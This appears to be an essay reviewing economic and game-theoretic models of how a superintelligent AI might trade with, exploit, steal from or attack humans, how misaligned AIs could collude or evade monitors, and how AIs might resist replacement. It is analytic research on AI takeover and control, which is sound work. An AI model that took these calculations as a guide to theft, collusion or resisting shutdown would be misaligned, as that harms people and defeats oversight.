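*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models an AI that far exceeds the best humans in ability and gives no weight to their welfare. The AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

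In the first version, humans can still punish theft, but they will do so only if retaking the zinc and punishing the AI leaves them better off than accepting the loss. In that case, the AI expects to be worse off for stealing, so it trades. Otherwise, it steals and nobody responds. Thompson compares this to the way societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would be too expensive. An AI that understood this could steal small amounts from many people without provoking a response.

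Thompson then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals in neighbouring areas. If it takes everything, people will move some of their production to a rival that takes less. It could instead skim, taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets by taking everything once, T what it gets each period by skimming, and s what it gets each period after people have left. Skimming is better if

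T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2. The AI gives up 4 now to avoid losing 8 later, so it skims if its discount factor is at least 0.5. This protects people only if they have somewhere better to go. If the AIs colluded, or all took equally large amounts, moving would not help them.

The same inequality applies when people cannot leave. An AI that controls everyone can take all the zinc now, but people who have lost everything will produce less later. A patient AI therefore taxes them and leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting claim on a population's output has an interest in its prosperity. Thompson applies it even to slavery, where a patient AI would provide food, healthcare and education if these increased what it could extract.

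Thompson assumes the AI earns more by skimming or taxing than by paying for zinc, so it no longer trades. It exploits people in both versions, and patience only limits how much it takes.

Patience has the opposite effect in Saklakov's model, where the patient AI is the one that attacks. Both AIs are protecting their future income, but humans threaten that income in Saklakov's model, whereas Thompson's AI depends on humans to produce it. Thompson therefore warns that making AIs short-sighted, which some researchers have proposed as a safety measure, could backfire by encouraging them to grab everything at once.

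Thompson expects an AI to be patient because backups give it no natural lifespan, but backups don't help an AI whose developer is about to replace it. If the AI in the numerical example has a discount factor of 0.9 and a 50% chance of losing its position each period, it will value the next period's takings only 45% as much as this period's. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so it will take everything now. Threatening to shut an AI down could therefore make it steal more if the threat is too weak to stop it from stealing.

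The final version gives the AI only one opportunity to deal with humans, so stealing now doesn't reduce what it can take later. If people have a large stock of zinc, the AI steals it. But people who expect this can produce just enough to live on. The AI then chooses between stealing almost nothing, leaving people alone, and paying in advance for zinc that doesn't exist yet. If trade is worth 5 to the AI when the zinc arrives, and ignoring humans is worth 4 now, it pays in advance as long as its discount factor is at least 0.8. Thompson adapted this from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

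In the model, the AI can't take back its payment once it has the zinc, and the trade depends on this. A real AI this powerful might well take the payment back, unless people had already eaten it.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if humans can't punish the AI, humans can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This is less reassuring because the AI might be more interested in the land and energy humans use than in what they produce with them.

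### When humans' resources are worth more than their output

Suppose a town makes zinc, and the AI can take zinc worth 30 a year without discouraging the town from making more. The town's land and electricity would be worth 100 a year to the AI if it used them for its own machines, so clearing the town would gain it 70 a year. If the AI values each year 99% as much as the one before, that gain is worth 7,000 today, and it would clear the town if doing so cost less than that. If it values each year only half as much, the gain is worth 140, and it would clear the town only if doing so cost no more than 140.

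A more patient AI is less likely to steal the town's zinc but more likely to take its land. A short-sighted AI might steal everything in the warehouse, but it wouldn't start a long and expensive eviction to get the land.

Thompson's main answer to the worry that an AI might not need human output is comparative advantage. Even if the AI could make zinc faster than any human, it would gain by leaving zinc to humans and using its computing time for something more valuable, such as engineering problems that humans can't solve. This is a good reason to think human work could keep some value, but that work might still be worth less to the AI than the food, land and power humans use. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people may keep well-paid jobs because the supply of AI is limited. But as Mohseni notes, Smith makes an exception if energy can be turned into more computing, since starving humans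 to build more AI could then be profitable.

Horses are a discouraging precedent. After tractors and motor vehicles took over their work, the United States lost most of its horses and mules. Many of the horses could presumably still have done useful work, but not enough to cover the cost of keeping them.

Thompson also considers an AI that wants nothing humans have but harms them, for example through pollution. Humans might bribe it to stop, and they would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But this AI is by assumption indifferent to what humans own, so they have nothing to bribe it with.

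### Leverage

Mohseni's model, part of which appeared in the previous section, includes a measure of how much the AI needs humans. The AI and humans divide 1 unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where s now stands for how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had everything and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. If AI raises s to 4, humans can get the same payoff from a quarter of the resources, since 4 × 0.25 = 1. With less than a quarter, they would be worse off than before AI.

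The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. Suppose for now that it doesn't care about humans at all. If it keeps everything, it produces a fraction θ of its maximum output. If it leaves humans a share x that is enough to keep them working, it produces a fraction 1 − x. It prefers sharing only when x is less than 1 − θ.

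Humans need 0.25 of the resources, so a deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only when θ is below 0.75. If θ is 0.5, any human share between 0.25 and 0.5 would leave both better off. If θ is 0.9, the AI would give up at most 0.1 of the resources, and the human payoff would be 0.33, about half of what it was before AI. The AI's capability doesn't matter here, because a more capable AI produces proportionately more both with humans and without them.

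Humans have a second source of leverage if they can damage the AI when bargaining fails. Mohseni writes this damage as γ, a fraction of the most the AI could produce. The AI will then leave humans a share of up to 1 − θ + γ. A completely independent AI would give humans up to 0.3, more than they need, if they could destroy 30% of its potential output. If the AI then became ten times as productive but humans could do no more damage than before, γ would fall to 0.03. The human payoff could be no more than 0.11, less than a fifth of what it was before AI.

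Growth makes this outlook less bleak. In this model, if resources became s times as productive in human hands, humans would need only a 1/s share to be as well off as before. If s were 100, they would need 1%, and a γ of 0.03 would be more than enough. A tolerable deal with an independent, uncaring AI is therefore possible as long as γ is greater than 1/s. Whether that holds as the economy grows depends on whether human needs shrink faster than the damage humans can do, relative to the AI's output. Mohseni doubts that they will, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far.

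Even when a good deal exists, humans may not get it. An AI with overwhelming bargaining power needs to offer them only what they would have if talks broke down, or the minimum that keeps them working, whichever is better for them. If that minimum is a share of 0.05 and a breakdown would leave humans worse off, their payoff is 0.18. This can happen even if the AI can't do without their help. Mohseni calculated the outcome for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A mutually beneficial deal was possible without the AI caring about humans in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions Mohseni chose, so they aren't estimates of how likely a good outcome is.

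Competition between AIs for human partners can raise the human share, as in Thompson's model, but only up to 1 − θ. When several human groups can supply the same input, they lower the human share by underbidding one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A group therefore has leverage when it controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite controls the supply of computing and stays better off than before AI until θ passes 0.92, while the rest of the population comes to depend on the AI's goodwill at a much lower θ.

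### How much the AI would have to care

Once humans have no leverage, they depend on the AI's values. Mohseni gives the AI a degree of alignment, α, which is the weight it puts on the human payoff. It puts the remaining 1 − α on its own output. If κ is what a fully independent AI could produce with all the resources, leaving humans a quarter costs it 0.25κ and gives them 0.63. It won't prefer this to keeping everything unless

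0.63α > 0.25κ(1 − α)

If the AI has all the bargaining power, it needs to care even more, because it will choose the share it likes best among those humans will accept. The table shows the alignment needed when s is 4.

| AI's potential output (κ) | Minimum α under any form of bargaining | α needed if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

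The exact figures depend on the units used for each side's payoff, so the trend matters more. As κ grows, the required alignment approaches 1, because the AI gives up more of what it wants for each unit of resources it leaves to humans.

This trend depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals: as an AI becomes more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to humans. The premise fits an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, but not one that could satisfy its goals with half the available resources, since that AI would lose nothing by leaving humans a quarter. In Mohseni's calculations for highly independent AIs with strong bargaining positions, the median alignment required was 0.98 if the value of the AI's goals grew with its capability and 0.51 if it didn't. So whether AIs are resource-satiable matters a great deal in this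 model too, even though it doesn't involve a decision about whether to gamble.

### Whether helpful AIs would last

An AI that leaves resources to humans has less to use for copying itself. Mohseni considers a population in which AIs multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose aligned AIs leave a quarter of their resources to humans and misaligned ones leave nothing. Misaligned AIs will spread unless sanctions take at least a quarter of their resources on average. If monitors catch half of the misaligned AIs and confiscate 40% of the resources of each one caught, the average loss is 20%, so misaligned AIs spread. If monitors catch 70%, the average loss is 28%, and misaligned AIs die out.

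Using AIs as monitors creates a further problem, because misaligned AIs may not report one another. Suppose aligned monitors catch 90% of offenders and confiscate half their resources, but detection falls in proportion to the number of misaligned AIs. Misaligned AIs then die out if they start as less than about 44% of the population and take over if they start as more.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find that helping humans can benefit AIs even without sanctions. They consider families of AIs that share the same model and infrastructure, so one failure can disable a whole family at once. Humans then help to restore some of them and may favour those that have been useful. Helping humans slows a family's growth in normal times but can improve its chances of recovering after a failure. A family that never helped would grow fastest until the first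 serious failure, and then might not recover.

Suppose each generation of AIs has a 2% chance of a shared failure, and an AI that helps humans uses 10% of its resources to do so. If humans restore only the helpful AIs and the AIs can't restore themselves, natural selection favours families in which 20% of the members help. If the AIs gain a capacity to restore themselves equal to a tenth of the human capacity, that share falls to about 10%. It reaches zero when their capacity is about a fifth of the human one. If humans mistakenly restored 15% of unhelpful AIs and only 85% of helpful ones, selection would not sustain any help.

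Humans might not keep rewarding the right AIs either. Checking which ones have helped takes effort, and people who don't check can still get much of the benefit. A growing AI population would also spread human help more thinly, so the insurance would become less valuable to each AI. Even if some AIs kept helping, they might not help enough to prevent human decline. Lo and Zhao do find that complete dependence gives humans some protection. If AIs can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population leaves them more exposed to failures, so their own numbers fall before they can drive humans to extinction.

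Lo and Zhao use "alignment" to mean behaving helpfully, whereas in Mohseni's bargaining model it means caring about the human payoff. Because Lo and Zhao's AIs needn't care about anyone, their result is more surprising but also more fragile. Lo and Zhao are also less optimistic about sanctions, because if humans judge AIs by imperfect tests, severe penalties can favour AIs that evade the tests or only appear to comply.

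In both selection models, helpfulness needs some reward or sanction to survive competition, and AIs have less reason to help as they become independent. Neither model predicts how fast this would happen. Both also leave out much of what developers do, such as deliberately training the next generation to be more helpful than the last.

### The case for a settlement

Some people think trade would be enough to prevent conflict even with AIs whose goals are quite different from ours. Barnett (2024) argues in *Consider granting AIs freedom* that the first AIs with independent goals probably won't be able to take over the world. Such AIs have a reason to hide their goals or escape if humans can modify them or shut them down at any time, but they can pursue their goals openly if they can own property and make contracts.

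Barnett's example is a paperclip-maximiser of roughly human ability. It could steal money to buy paperclips, but if humans caught it and deactivated it, it would make no more paperclips. It would do better to earn money and buy them legally. Barnett accepts that this argument wouldn't apply to an AI that valued stealing as an end in itself, but thinks that few possible agents have such goals.

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) makes a similar argument using game theory. Under present law an AI is its developer's property, and the developer will want to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%. The AI expects this and resists, which makes humans more determined to stop it. Salib and Goldstein argue that whatever one side does, the other then does best by trying to disable it, though both would prefer peace. Threatening the AI with further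 punishment has little effect, because it already expects humans to turn it off.

They don't think that a legal right not to be shut down would solve this by itself. Humans couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs became more powerful, and it would make AIs better off only by making humans worse off. Trade, by contrast, benefits both sides. An AI might exchange a cancer treatment for computing power, for instance, and a court could enforce the deal. No court could enforce a promise not to destroy humanity, since nobody would be left to sue, but a long series of small deals could give an AI more to gain from continued trade than from destroying humanity.

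Suppose attacking humans would gain an AI 60 units once, while trading with them would gain it 5 a year. If it values each year's gains 95% as much as the previous year's, trading is worth 100 units to it, so it trades. If human work becomes less useful and trading brings in only 2 units a year, trading is worth 40, so the AI attacks. The argument therefore depends on humans continuing to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans could do so for longer than many people expect, partly because of comparative advantage, but they set aside AIs so capable that they need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking. Mohseni replies that human work must be worth more to the AI than the share of resources humans need, not merely have some value.

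A commenter on *Consider granting AIs freedom* objected that an AI will consider deception whenever it wants something that others don't want it to have, whatever the law allows. Owning property lets an AI make more paperclips, but it might make even more if it could also start pandemics. In the commenter's example, humans are managing their side of a contract badly, and an AI could expect to double its wealth if they fell ill and died. It has a 40% chance of being caught if it causes their deaths. If it values every unit of wealth equally and would lose everything if caught, it would break even at a 50% chance of being caught, so it should make the attempt.

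Barnett answered that people with very different values mostly live together peacefully, and cited Fearon's view that war results from failed bargaining. On this view, people should be able to write laws under which most AIs would have no strong reason to hurt anyone. The commenter replied that most people never seriously look for ways to profit from crime, because they care about fitting in, and that a society of AIs without this motive would need much stricter enforcement. In the pandemic example, Fearon's peaceful alternative would also amount to extortion, because humans would be paying the AI not to release the disease. An AI that could profit from a secret attack might not be able to threaten one openly, and if humans did pay, it could demand more later.

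The objection about secrecy seems the strongest of these. Trade and punishment restrain an AI only to the extent that it expects to lose something by cheating, and an AI that can cheat without being identified may expect to lose nothing. Barnett's argument is more convincing for AIs of roughly human ability in a world where humans still control most of the machinery, which is the case Barnett mainly has in mind.

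Barnett argues that once an AI no longer needs humans, it also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni partly agrees. If the AI can get everything it wants without touching anything humans have, humans can carry on as before. And if the AI's goals are limited, it may need to give up little to satisfy people who want only a comfortable life. But an AI could hurt humans without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy. People may also want to keep the power to correct the AI, which could hinder it much more than supporting them in comfort would.

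### Exploitation without a fight

Neither Thompson's monopolist nor Mohseni's AI with overwhelming bargaining power needs to destroy anything, because humans would only lose more by resisting or refusing its terms. Exploiting victims carries little risk of conflict when they know this, or when they never discover the exploitation.

Exploiting humans is riskier when they can still do serious damage and misjudge their chances, as Goldstein expects them to. Open conflict may therefore be most likely while AIs are strong enough to challenge humans but not so strong that resistance is obviously hopeless.

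An AI's attitude to risk also matters most during this period. In the earlier example, five AIs each held a fifth of a region's computing capacity. Two would refuse to attack if they had a 30% chance of success, but at 99% only the AI that already had all the capacity it could use would refuse. When an AI is almost certain to win, its caution no longer protects anyone, and what it does depends on whether it wants more than it has, needs its victims to keep working, and minds hurting them.

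## What changes when several AIs have different values

Most of the models in the previous section describe conflict between AIs and humans, and include rival AIs only as competitors for what humans produce. But rival AIs could also fight each other, or join forces against someone weaker. Some people hope that AIs with different values would keep one another in check, so that humans could side with one against another. Others expect the AIs to take what humans have and divide it among themselves.

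### Two AIs and a weaker party

Suppose AI A wants to calculate pi, AI B wants to design staplers, and humans want to carry on living as they do. A and B each control 40 units of a region's resources, and humans control 20. All three value every unit equally, and each side's fighting strength equals the number of units it started with.

Polborn and Polborn (2025), in *Power Consolidation*, study struggles like this among three members of a ruling group. In their model, an attacker of strength *a* beats a defender of strength *d* with probability

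a^α / (a^α + d^α)

where α measures how reliably the stronger side wins. Allies add their strengths together, and the losers get nothing. Let α be 2, and suppose (as Polborn and Polborn's main model does not) that each fight destroys a tenth of whatever is left. The table shows how many units each party can expect.

| What happens | A | B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps the peace | 40 | 40 | 20 |
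| A and B attack humans and share equally | 42.4 | 42.4 | 5.3 |
| A and humans attack B and share in proportion to strength | 41.5 | 27.7 | 20.8 |
| A and humans attack B, then A attacks humans | 44.9 | 27.7 | 11.2 |

If both AIs compete for human support, only one can get it. If each is equally likely to be chosen and the two then share in proportion to strength, each AI's expected share is 34.6 units. Both would do better under peace, because whatever one AI takes, the other loses, and the AIs also have to bear the damage and compensate humans for their help. If the AIs attack humans instead, they can also divide what they take from humans.

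The AIs would gain from attacking humans together only if the human share were neither too small nor too large. If humans held 10 units and the AIs held 45 each, the AIs would almost certainly win, but the fight would destroy as much as they took, and each would expect to end up with slightly less than 45. If humans held half of everything, the AIs would win only half the time and would again do better by not attacking.

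A does best in the table by using humans to defeat B and then turning on the humans. Humans who could count on peace would refuse to help, since they would expect 11.2 units from helping and 20 from peace. But if they thought A would otherwise join B in attacking them, they would expect only 5.3 from refusing, so they might help A even if they knew it would betray them. Polborn and Polborn find a similar effect when the middle player attacks the strongest. The weakest player would prefer peace, but may join the attack to avoid facing the strongest player alone later.

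### The case for an alliance against humans

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* considers a scenario with several AIs of roughly equal power, all far more capable than humans, whose goals match neither ours nor one another's. It argues that humans could not play these AIs off against each other for long.

Part of the argument is that good reasoners become more alike as they improve, because they are all trying to predict the same world. One AI could then predict another by examining its own reasoning. If it concludes that it should join a conspiracy and share the gains honestly, it can expect the other to conclude the same, even if humans never let them talk. Humans reason differently, so neither AI could include them in such a silent deal.

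The AIs could also make the deal enforceable by building a joint successor with a weighted mixture of their values, the value handshake described earlier. Humans who had not learned how to specify their own values couldn't check whether the successor shared them. An AI could help them check, but it would have little reason to, because adding humans to the deal would shrink the AIs' shares.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a fictional scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, includes such a deal. Two AIs, whose goals conflict with those of their developers, merge into one entity, with copies of both working throughout the same company so that neither can betray the other. A commenter describes a later treaty that limits one AI to 25% of the resources in space and the other to 50%, and leaves the rest to human markets. A ruling superintelligence enforces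 these limits. The story illustrates how a deal between AIs could leave humans with something, but it isn't evidence that this would happen.

*A Common-Sense Case* also makes a simpler argument, about the speed of communication. Suppose a tribe offers to help one colonial power against another. The two powers meet many times before the tribe next meets its chosen ally, and the rival learns about the offer and makes the ally a better one. Neither power likes the other, but they can negotiate much faster with each other than with the tribe. Two AIs could likewise exchange many proposals while humans were still discussing the first.

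### Why the alliance might fail

A commenter on the post objected that colonial powers mostly competed with one another, and often fought, while local peoples took sides. The commenter thought that the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot or the Susquehannock, and that the choice of allies seemed to have mattered. The post's author asked how often colonised peoples ended up better off. Both points seem right. Because the colonisers didn't unite, the peoples they colonised had some options, but these usually weren't enough to save them.

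The argument from similar reasoning also has a gap, because A and B could both want to attack humans but make incompatible demands about how to divide the gains. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* illustrates this kind of problem with two people who would rather go to a concert together than alone, though one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they can't talk, they may well end up at different concerts.

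Another commenter doubted that AIs would have the chance to conspire. Developers could give each copy one short task, no memory of earlier tasks and no way to tell whether anyone was watching. This might work for checking a treatment plan, but it is harder with an agent that has to work on one project for weeks.

Even if A and B agree on terms, either might turn on the other after they have beaten humans. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) found that under simple majority rule, ruling groups of three can last but groups of two generally can't. The stronger of two partners can remove the weaker, so the weaker has a reason to keep a third member. Suppose A has 41 units of power, B has 39, humans have 20, and the stronger side always wins. B should then refuse to attack humans, because without them A could defeat B.

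That protection weakens when fights are less predictable. If α is 2 and fighting destroys nothing, B has about a 45% chance of outlasting both humans and A and holding all 100 units. That is better on average than the 39 units it has now, so B joins the attack even though it expects A to turn on it next. Polborn and Polborn compare this with the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death. Stalin allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then with three other colleagues against Kamenev and Zinoviev, and by 1930 had driven out those three as well.

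More destructive fighting doesn't necessarily help the weakest party either. If each fight destroys a tenth of what is left, then once humans are gone, A does better by sharing with B than by attacking it. B therefore has less to fear from joining A against humans.

But betrayal might not require a destructive fight. Suppose B could lock A out of every machine after they had beaten humans. With equal holdings of 40 units again, A should join the attack only if it thinks B is at least 94% likely to keep the deal. If their goals overlapped enough that A valued a unit in B's hands half as much as one in its own, 83% would be enough. If A valued the two equally, it wouldn't need to trust B at all. Different values therefore give humans some protection, because A would lose more if B betrayed it. They may also make betrayal harder to rule out, since A can't infer what would tempt B from what would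 tempt A.

The same mistrust could lead the AIs to fight each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* treats conflict and collusion as separate dangers, where collusion means AIs cooperating when humans wanted them to compete. Avoiding one may not help with the other. If A and B fight while humans stay out, humans can expect 16.2 units rather than 20, because the winner can attack them afterwards and both fights destroy resources. If humans joined A against B and A then turned on the humans, the humans could expect only 11.2 units.

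### One dominant AI or many

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use the term "polarity problem" for the question of whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. In a draft paper, they model a race in which the first powerful AI prepares to disable the second, while the second prepares a defence. The first AI ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time

where the lag is how long after the first AI the second one appears. If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 3, and the lag is 15 days, the second AI is safe after 18 days and both survive. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes only 6, the first AI wins easily. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attacks may be quicker to prepare than defences, partly because an attacker in cybersecurity needs to find only one weakness that the defender has missed.

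Adding more AIs makes domination harder. An AI with a 90% chance of disabling any one rival has only a 39% chance of disabling all nine of its rivals, if the outcomes are independent. Each AI also has more potential attackers, which makes defence more valuable. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself, because a stronger rival might strike first. These models assume that the AIs don't bargain and that each chooses only once, so we can learn little from them about the alliances discussed above.

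Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that humans would be safer with many AIs than with a single dominant one. Suppose each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. A single dominant AI would then have a 90% chance of being misaligned. Among many AIs, about a tenth would be aligned, and others might want humans in their coalitions, much as large states want small states as allies. The main danger is that humans become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs.

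Having more AIs also makes it more likely that at least one is aggressive. Suppose each AI independently has a 10% chance of being aligned and a 5% chance of being so aggressive that it would attack others at the first opportunity.

| Number of AIs | At least one aligned | At least one aggressive | At least one aligned and none aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% | 33% |
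| 10 | 65% | 40% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% | 32% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% | 8% |

On these assumptions, the chance of having an aligned AI and no aggressive one is highest with about ten AIs. But how much a single AI matters depends on what it can do alone. One aggressive AI among fifty could be disastrous if attack is easy, but the other forty-nine could contain it if defence is easy. One aligned AI among fifty could warn humans about a conspiracy, but it probably couldn't win a war for them.

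### When the AIs' values are correlated

Developers train AIs on much of the same data using similar methods, so whatever makes one AI aligned or aggressive may do the same to the others. (A later section covers how similar current models are.) We can represent this simply by assuming some chance that all the AIs get the same values, and that otherwise each gets its values independently. The table compares three cases for ten AIs.

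| Outcome | Always independent | 50% chance of shared values | Always shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one aligned | 65% | 38% | 10% |
| More than half aligned | 0.015% | 5% | 10% |
| At least one aggressive | 40% | 23% | 5% |
| All ten aggressive | almost 0% | 2.5% | 5% |

The average number of aligned AIs is one in all three cases, but correlation makes extreme outcomes more likely. If humans need only one honest AI to warn them, independent values are better. If they need most of the AIs on their side, shared values are far better, because a majority will almost never be aligned when each AI independently has a 10% chance. Correlation also makes it less likely that at least one AI is aggressive, but if one is, there may be no peaceful AIs to restrain it.

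Extra AIs therefore protect humans much less than one might expect from their number. If all ten share the same values, the chance that none is aligned is 90%, the same as with only one AI. If they also share the same security flaws, a method that disables one rival might disable all nine, which would raise the chance of total victory in the earlier example from 39% back to 90%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that making AIs more varied would reduce this danger but make it harder to align them all by the same method.

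If AIs had different values because each was aligned with its own user, they could also come into conflict when their users' interests diverged, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out. Two AIs that faithfully served rival governments would both be aligned in this sense, but neither would be neutral if the governments went to war.

### Gains from trade

Different goals can also make peace more valuable. Suppose A and B share 100 units of computing capacity and 100 units of metal. A values each unit of computing at 3 and each unit of metal at 1, while B values computing at 1 and metal at 3. If they split both resources equally, each gets a value of 200. If A takes all the computing and B takes all the metal, each gets 300.

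Suppose A could instead fight for everything, but fighting would destroy a tenth of it and leave the loser with nothing. Winning would be worth 360 to A, so A would need a 56% chance of winning to break even under the equal split, but an 83% chance after the trade. If both AIs valued computing and metal equally, they would gain nothing by trading, and the figure would stay at 56%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AI that attacked and failed might lose its trading partners, which is another reason not to attack.

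This trade depends on the AIs wanting different resources, which unrelated goals don't guarantee. But AIs that want the same resource can still trade if they differ in patience. Suppose A and B each have 50 units of computing this year and 50 next year. A values both years' units equally, while B values next year's half as much as this year's. A could give B 35 units now for all 50 of B's next year. By each AI's own valuation, A's total would rise from 100 to 115 and B's from 75 to 85. But A would have to trust B to hand over the machines next year, so the trade could fail for the same reason a peace treaty could.

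Differences in attitudes to risk also create opportunities for trade. Suppose A owns a project with an even chance of producing 100 units or nothing, and its utility is the square root of the number of units it gets. A would sell the project for any certain payment above 25 units. If B values every unit equally, it would pay up to 50, so both would gain from a sale at 40. Two AIs with the same attitude to risk would have less reason to make this trade, though they might still share the risk.

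These gains go to whoever takes part in the trade, and AIs that trade well with each other could also profit more from dividing up human property. Suppose humans held 20 units of computing and 20 of metal. Two AIs that valued both resources at 2 per unit could take and divide them, each getting a value of 40. A and B, which want different things, could each get 60.

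## What human and animal conflict suggests

Nobody has seen AGIs go to war, so the only long record of conflict between agents with different aims comes from humans and other animals. It covers a wide range of circumstances but a narrow range of values. Every party to these conflicts evolved, and none could copy itself or let a rival inspect its mind. We can therefore learn more from it about why agents with ordinary wants fight than about agents whose wants no human shares.

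### Whether different groups fight more

*War and Relatedness* (Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2013) found that countries with different cultures and values are less likely to go to war with each other than countries with similar ones, contrary to what many people assume.

The study used records of disputes between 1816 and 2001 for 13,175 pairs of countries. A dispute counted as a conflict if it reached at least 3 on a scale from 0 (no military conflict) to 5 (a war with more than 1,000 battle deaths). Only 5.6% of the pairs ever had a conflict, and 2.1% fought a war.

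Spolaore and Wacziarg measured relatedness by genetic distance. When two populations live apart, random changes build up in genes that natural selection doesn't act on, so differences in those genes indicate how long ago the populations separated. The researchers had this measure for 42 populations, of which the Danes and the English were the closest pair, and averaged it over the ethnic groups in each country.

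Almost 54% of the pairs of countries that fought wars were in the most closely related quarter. Only ten pairs were in the most distant quarter, and seven of those included South Africa. South Africa counts as genetically distant from Europe because most of its people are African, but its wars mostly arose from quarrels between European powers and its European elite.

Neighbouring countries often have related populations, and they also have more opportunities to fight. Before adjustment, a one-standard-deviation increase in genetic distance goes with a 69% lower probability of conflict. After Spolaore and Wacziarg allow for borders, distance, access to the sea and colonial history, the figure is about 24%, which would lower an average pair's chance of conflict from 5.6% to about 4.3%. The effect also holds after the Cold War and for pairs without a European country. Unmeasured contact between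 neighbours might explain some of the remaining effect, though adding more geographical measures after the first four made little difference.

### Sandwiches and television

Spolaore and Wacziarg explain the result by imagining two people in a room with a ham sandwich and a chicken sandwich. If both prefer chicken, they may fight over it, but if their tastes differ, each can take one. When the two share a television, similar tastes make conflict less likely, because they can agree on what to watch. The sandwich is a rival good, since only one person can eat it, while the programme is a public good that both can enjoy. Countries have mostly fought over rival goods such as land, cities and natural resources.

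In their model, each population prefers one of two types of prize and inherits its parent population's preference with probability µ. If µ is 0.8, two populations that separated one period ago share a preference with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two that separated two periods ago do so with probability of about 0.56. When war is moderately expensive, a state fights only for the type of prize it prefers. War therefore requires both states to prefer the same type and the disputed prize to be of that type. Both conditions hold 34% of the time for the closer pair and 28% for the more distant one.

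The data measure ancestry, though, and related populations might share more than preferences. The 2009 version of *War and Relatedness* explained the effect by proposing that related populations interact more and so have more disputes. The published version, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2016), adds that rulers would rather conquer people like their own, who are likely to want similar policies. The 2013 version also found the effect in disputes that weren't about territory, which include attempts to change another country's government or policies. If the television example applied to those disputes, related countries should have fought less over them.

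Even if the explanation in terms of preferences is right, it offers only limited reassurance about AIs with unfamiliar values. An AI that calculates pi and one that designs staplers might have different goals, but both need energy and computing power, so they would still want the same resources.

In the model, let R be the value of the prize to a state that prefers its type, and let g be the fraction by which that value is lower for a state that prefers the other type. If the two states are equally strong, similarity affects the chance of war only when each state's losses from war itself would be between ½R(1 − g) and ½R. If the losses would be smaller, both will fight over either type, and if they would be larger, neither will fight. With g at 0.5, the range is 25% to 50% of R. Computing power is useful for so many goals that g might be only 0.05. The range would then be 47.5% to 50% of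 R, and having different goals would give the two AIs almost no protection.

Two AIs would be less likely to come into conflict if one mainly needed computing and the other metal. They could also share a goal so completely that neither minded which of them pursued it, whereas two nations that love the same city usually each want to rule it.

Different values could also cause trouble when the same decision applies to everyone. In *The Political Economy of Heterogeneity and Conflict*, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2017) expect dissimilar groups to have more conflict over public goods. In *Diversity and Conflict*, Arbatlı, Ashraf and colleagues (2015) find that more diverse societies have more internal conflict, which fits this expectation because people in one country share a government. AIs and humans might similarly have to share rules about when an AI may copy itself or who can shut it down.

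### How often rivals fight

Most of the pairs that Spolaore and Wacziarg studied never fought, but many were too far apart to have much reason to. Blattman (2022), in *Why We Fight*, reports figures for ethnic groups that lived close enough to compete. Africa had about one major case of ethnic violence a year for every two thousand pairs that might have fought. India had less than one riot a year per ten million people, and riots killed at most sixteen people per ten million, about a hundredth of the murder rate in a large American city. Fearon and Laitin, in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, also conclude that peace between ethnic groups is far more common than large-scale violence, and argue that formal and informal institutions usually keep quarrels between individuals from spreading.

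Blattman goes further in the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, writing that discussion and concessions have averted a thousand wars for every one that happened. He gives no count to support this number, so it is best read as a figure of speech. His more useful argument is that people who study only wars find hatred, poverty, weapons and foolish leaders behind them, but these are also common among rivals who stay at peace. For example, the European leaders who went to war in 1914 had managed several earlier crises without a general war.

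This is evidence that agents with opposed interests don't usually fight. But even a low rate of conflict per pair can produce a high total when there are many pairs. A hundred AIs would form 4,950 pairs, so at the African rate there would be about two and a half major conflicts a year. The African rate may also be a poor guide to AIs. Blattman argues that peace is common because war is ruinous, and an AI with backups in several countries might lose much less in a war than a village would.

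Peace can also be exploitative. Blattman notes that most empires on record offered weaker states the chance to avoid invasion by submitting and paying tribute. A count of wars therefore misses the exploitation of every state that accepted.

### Leaders who gain from war

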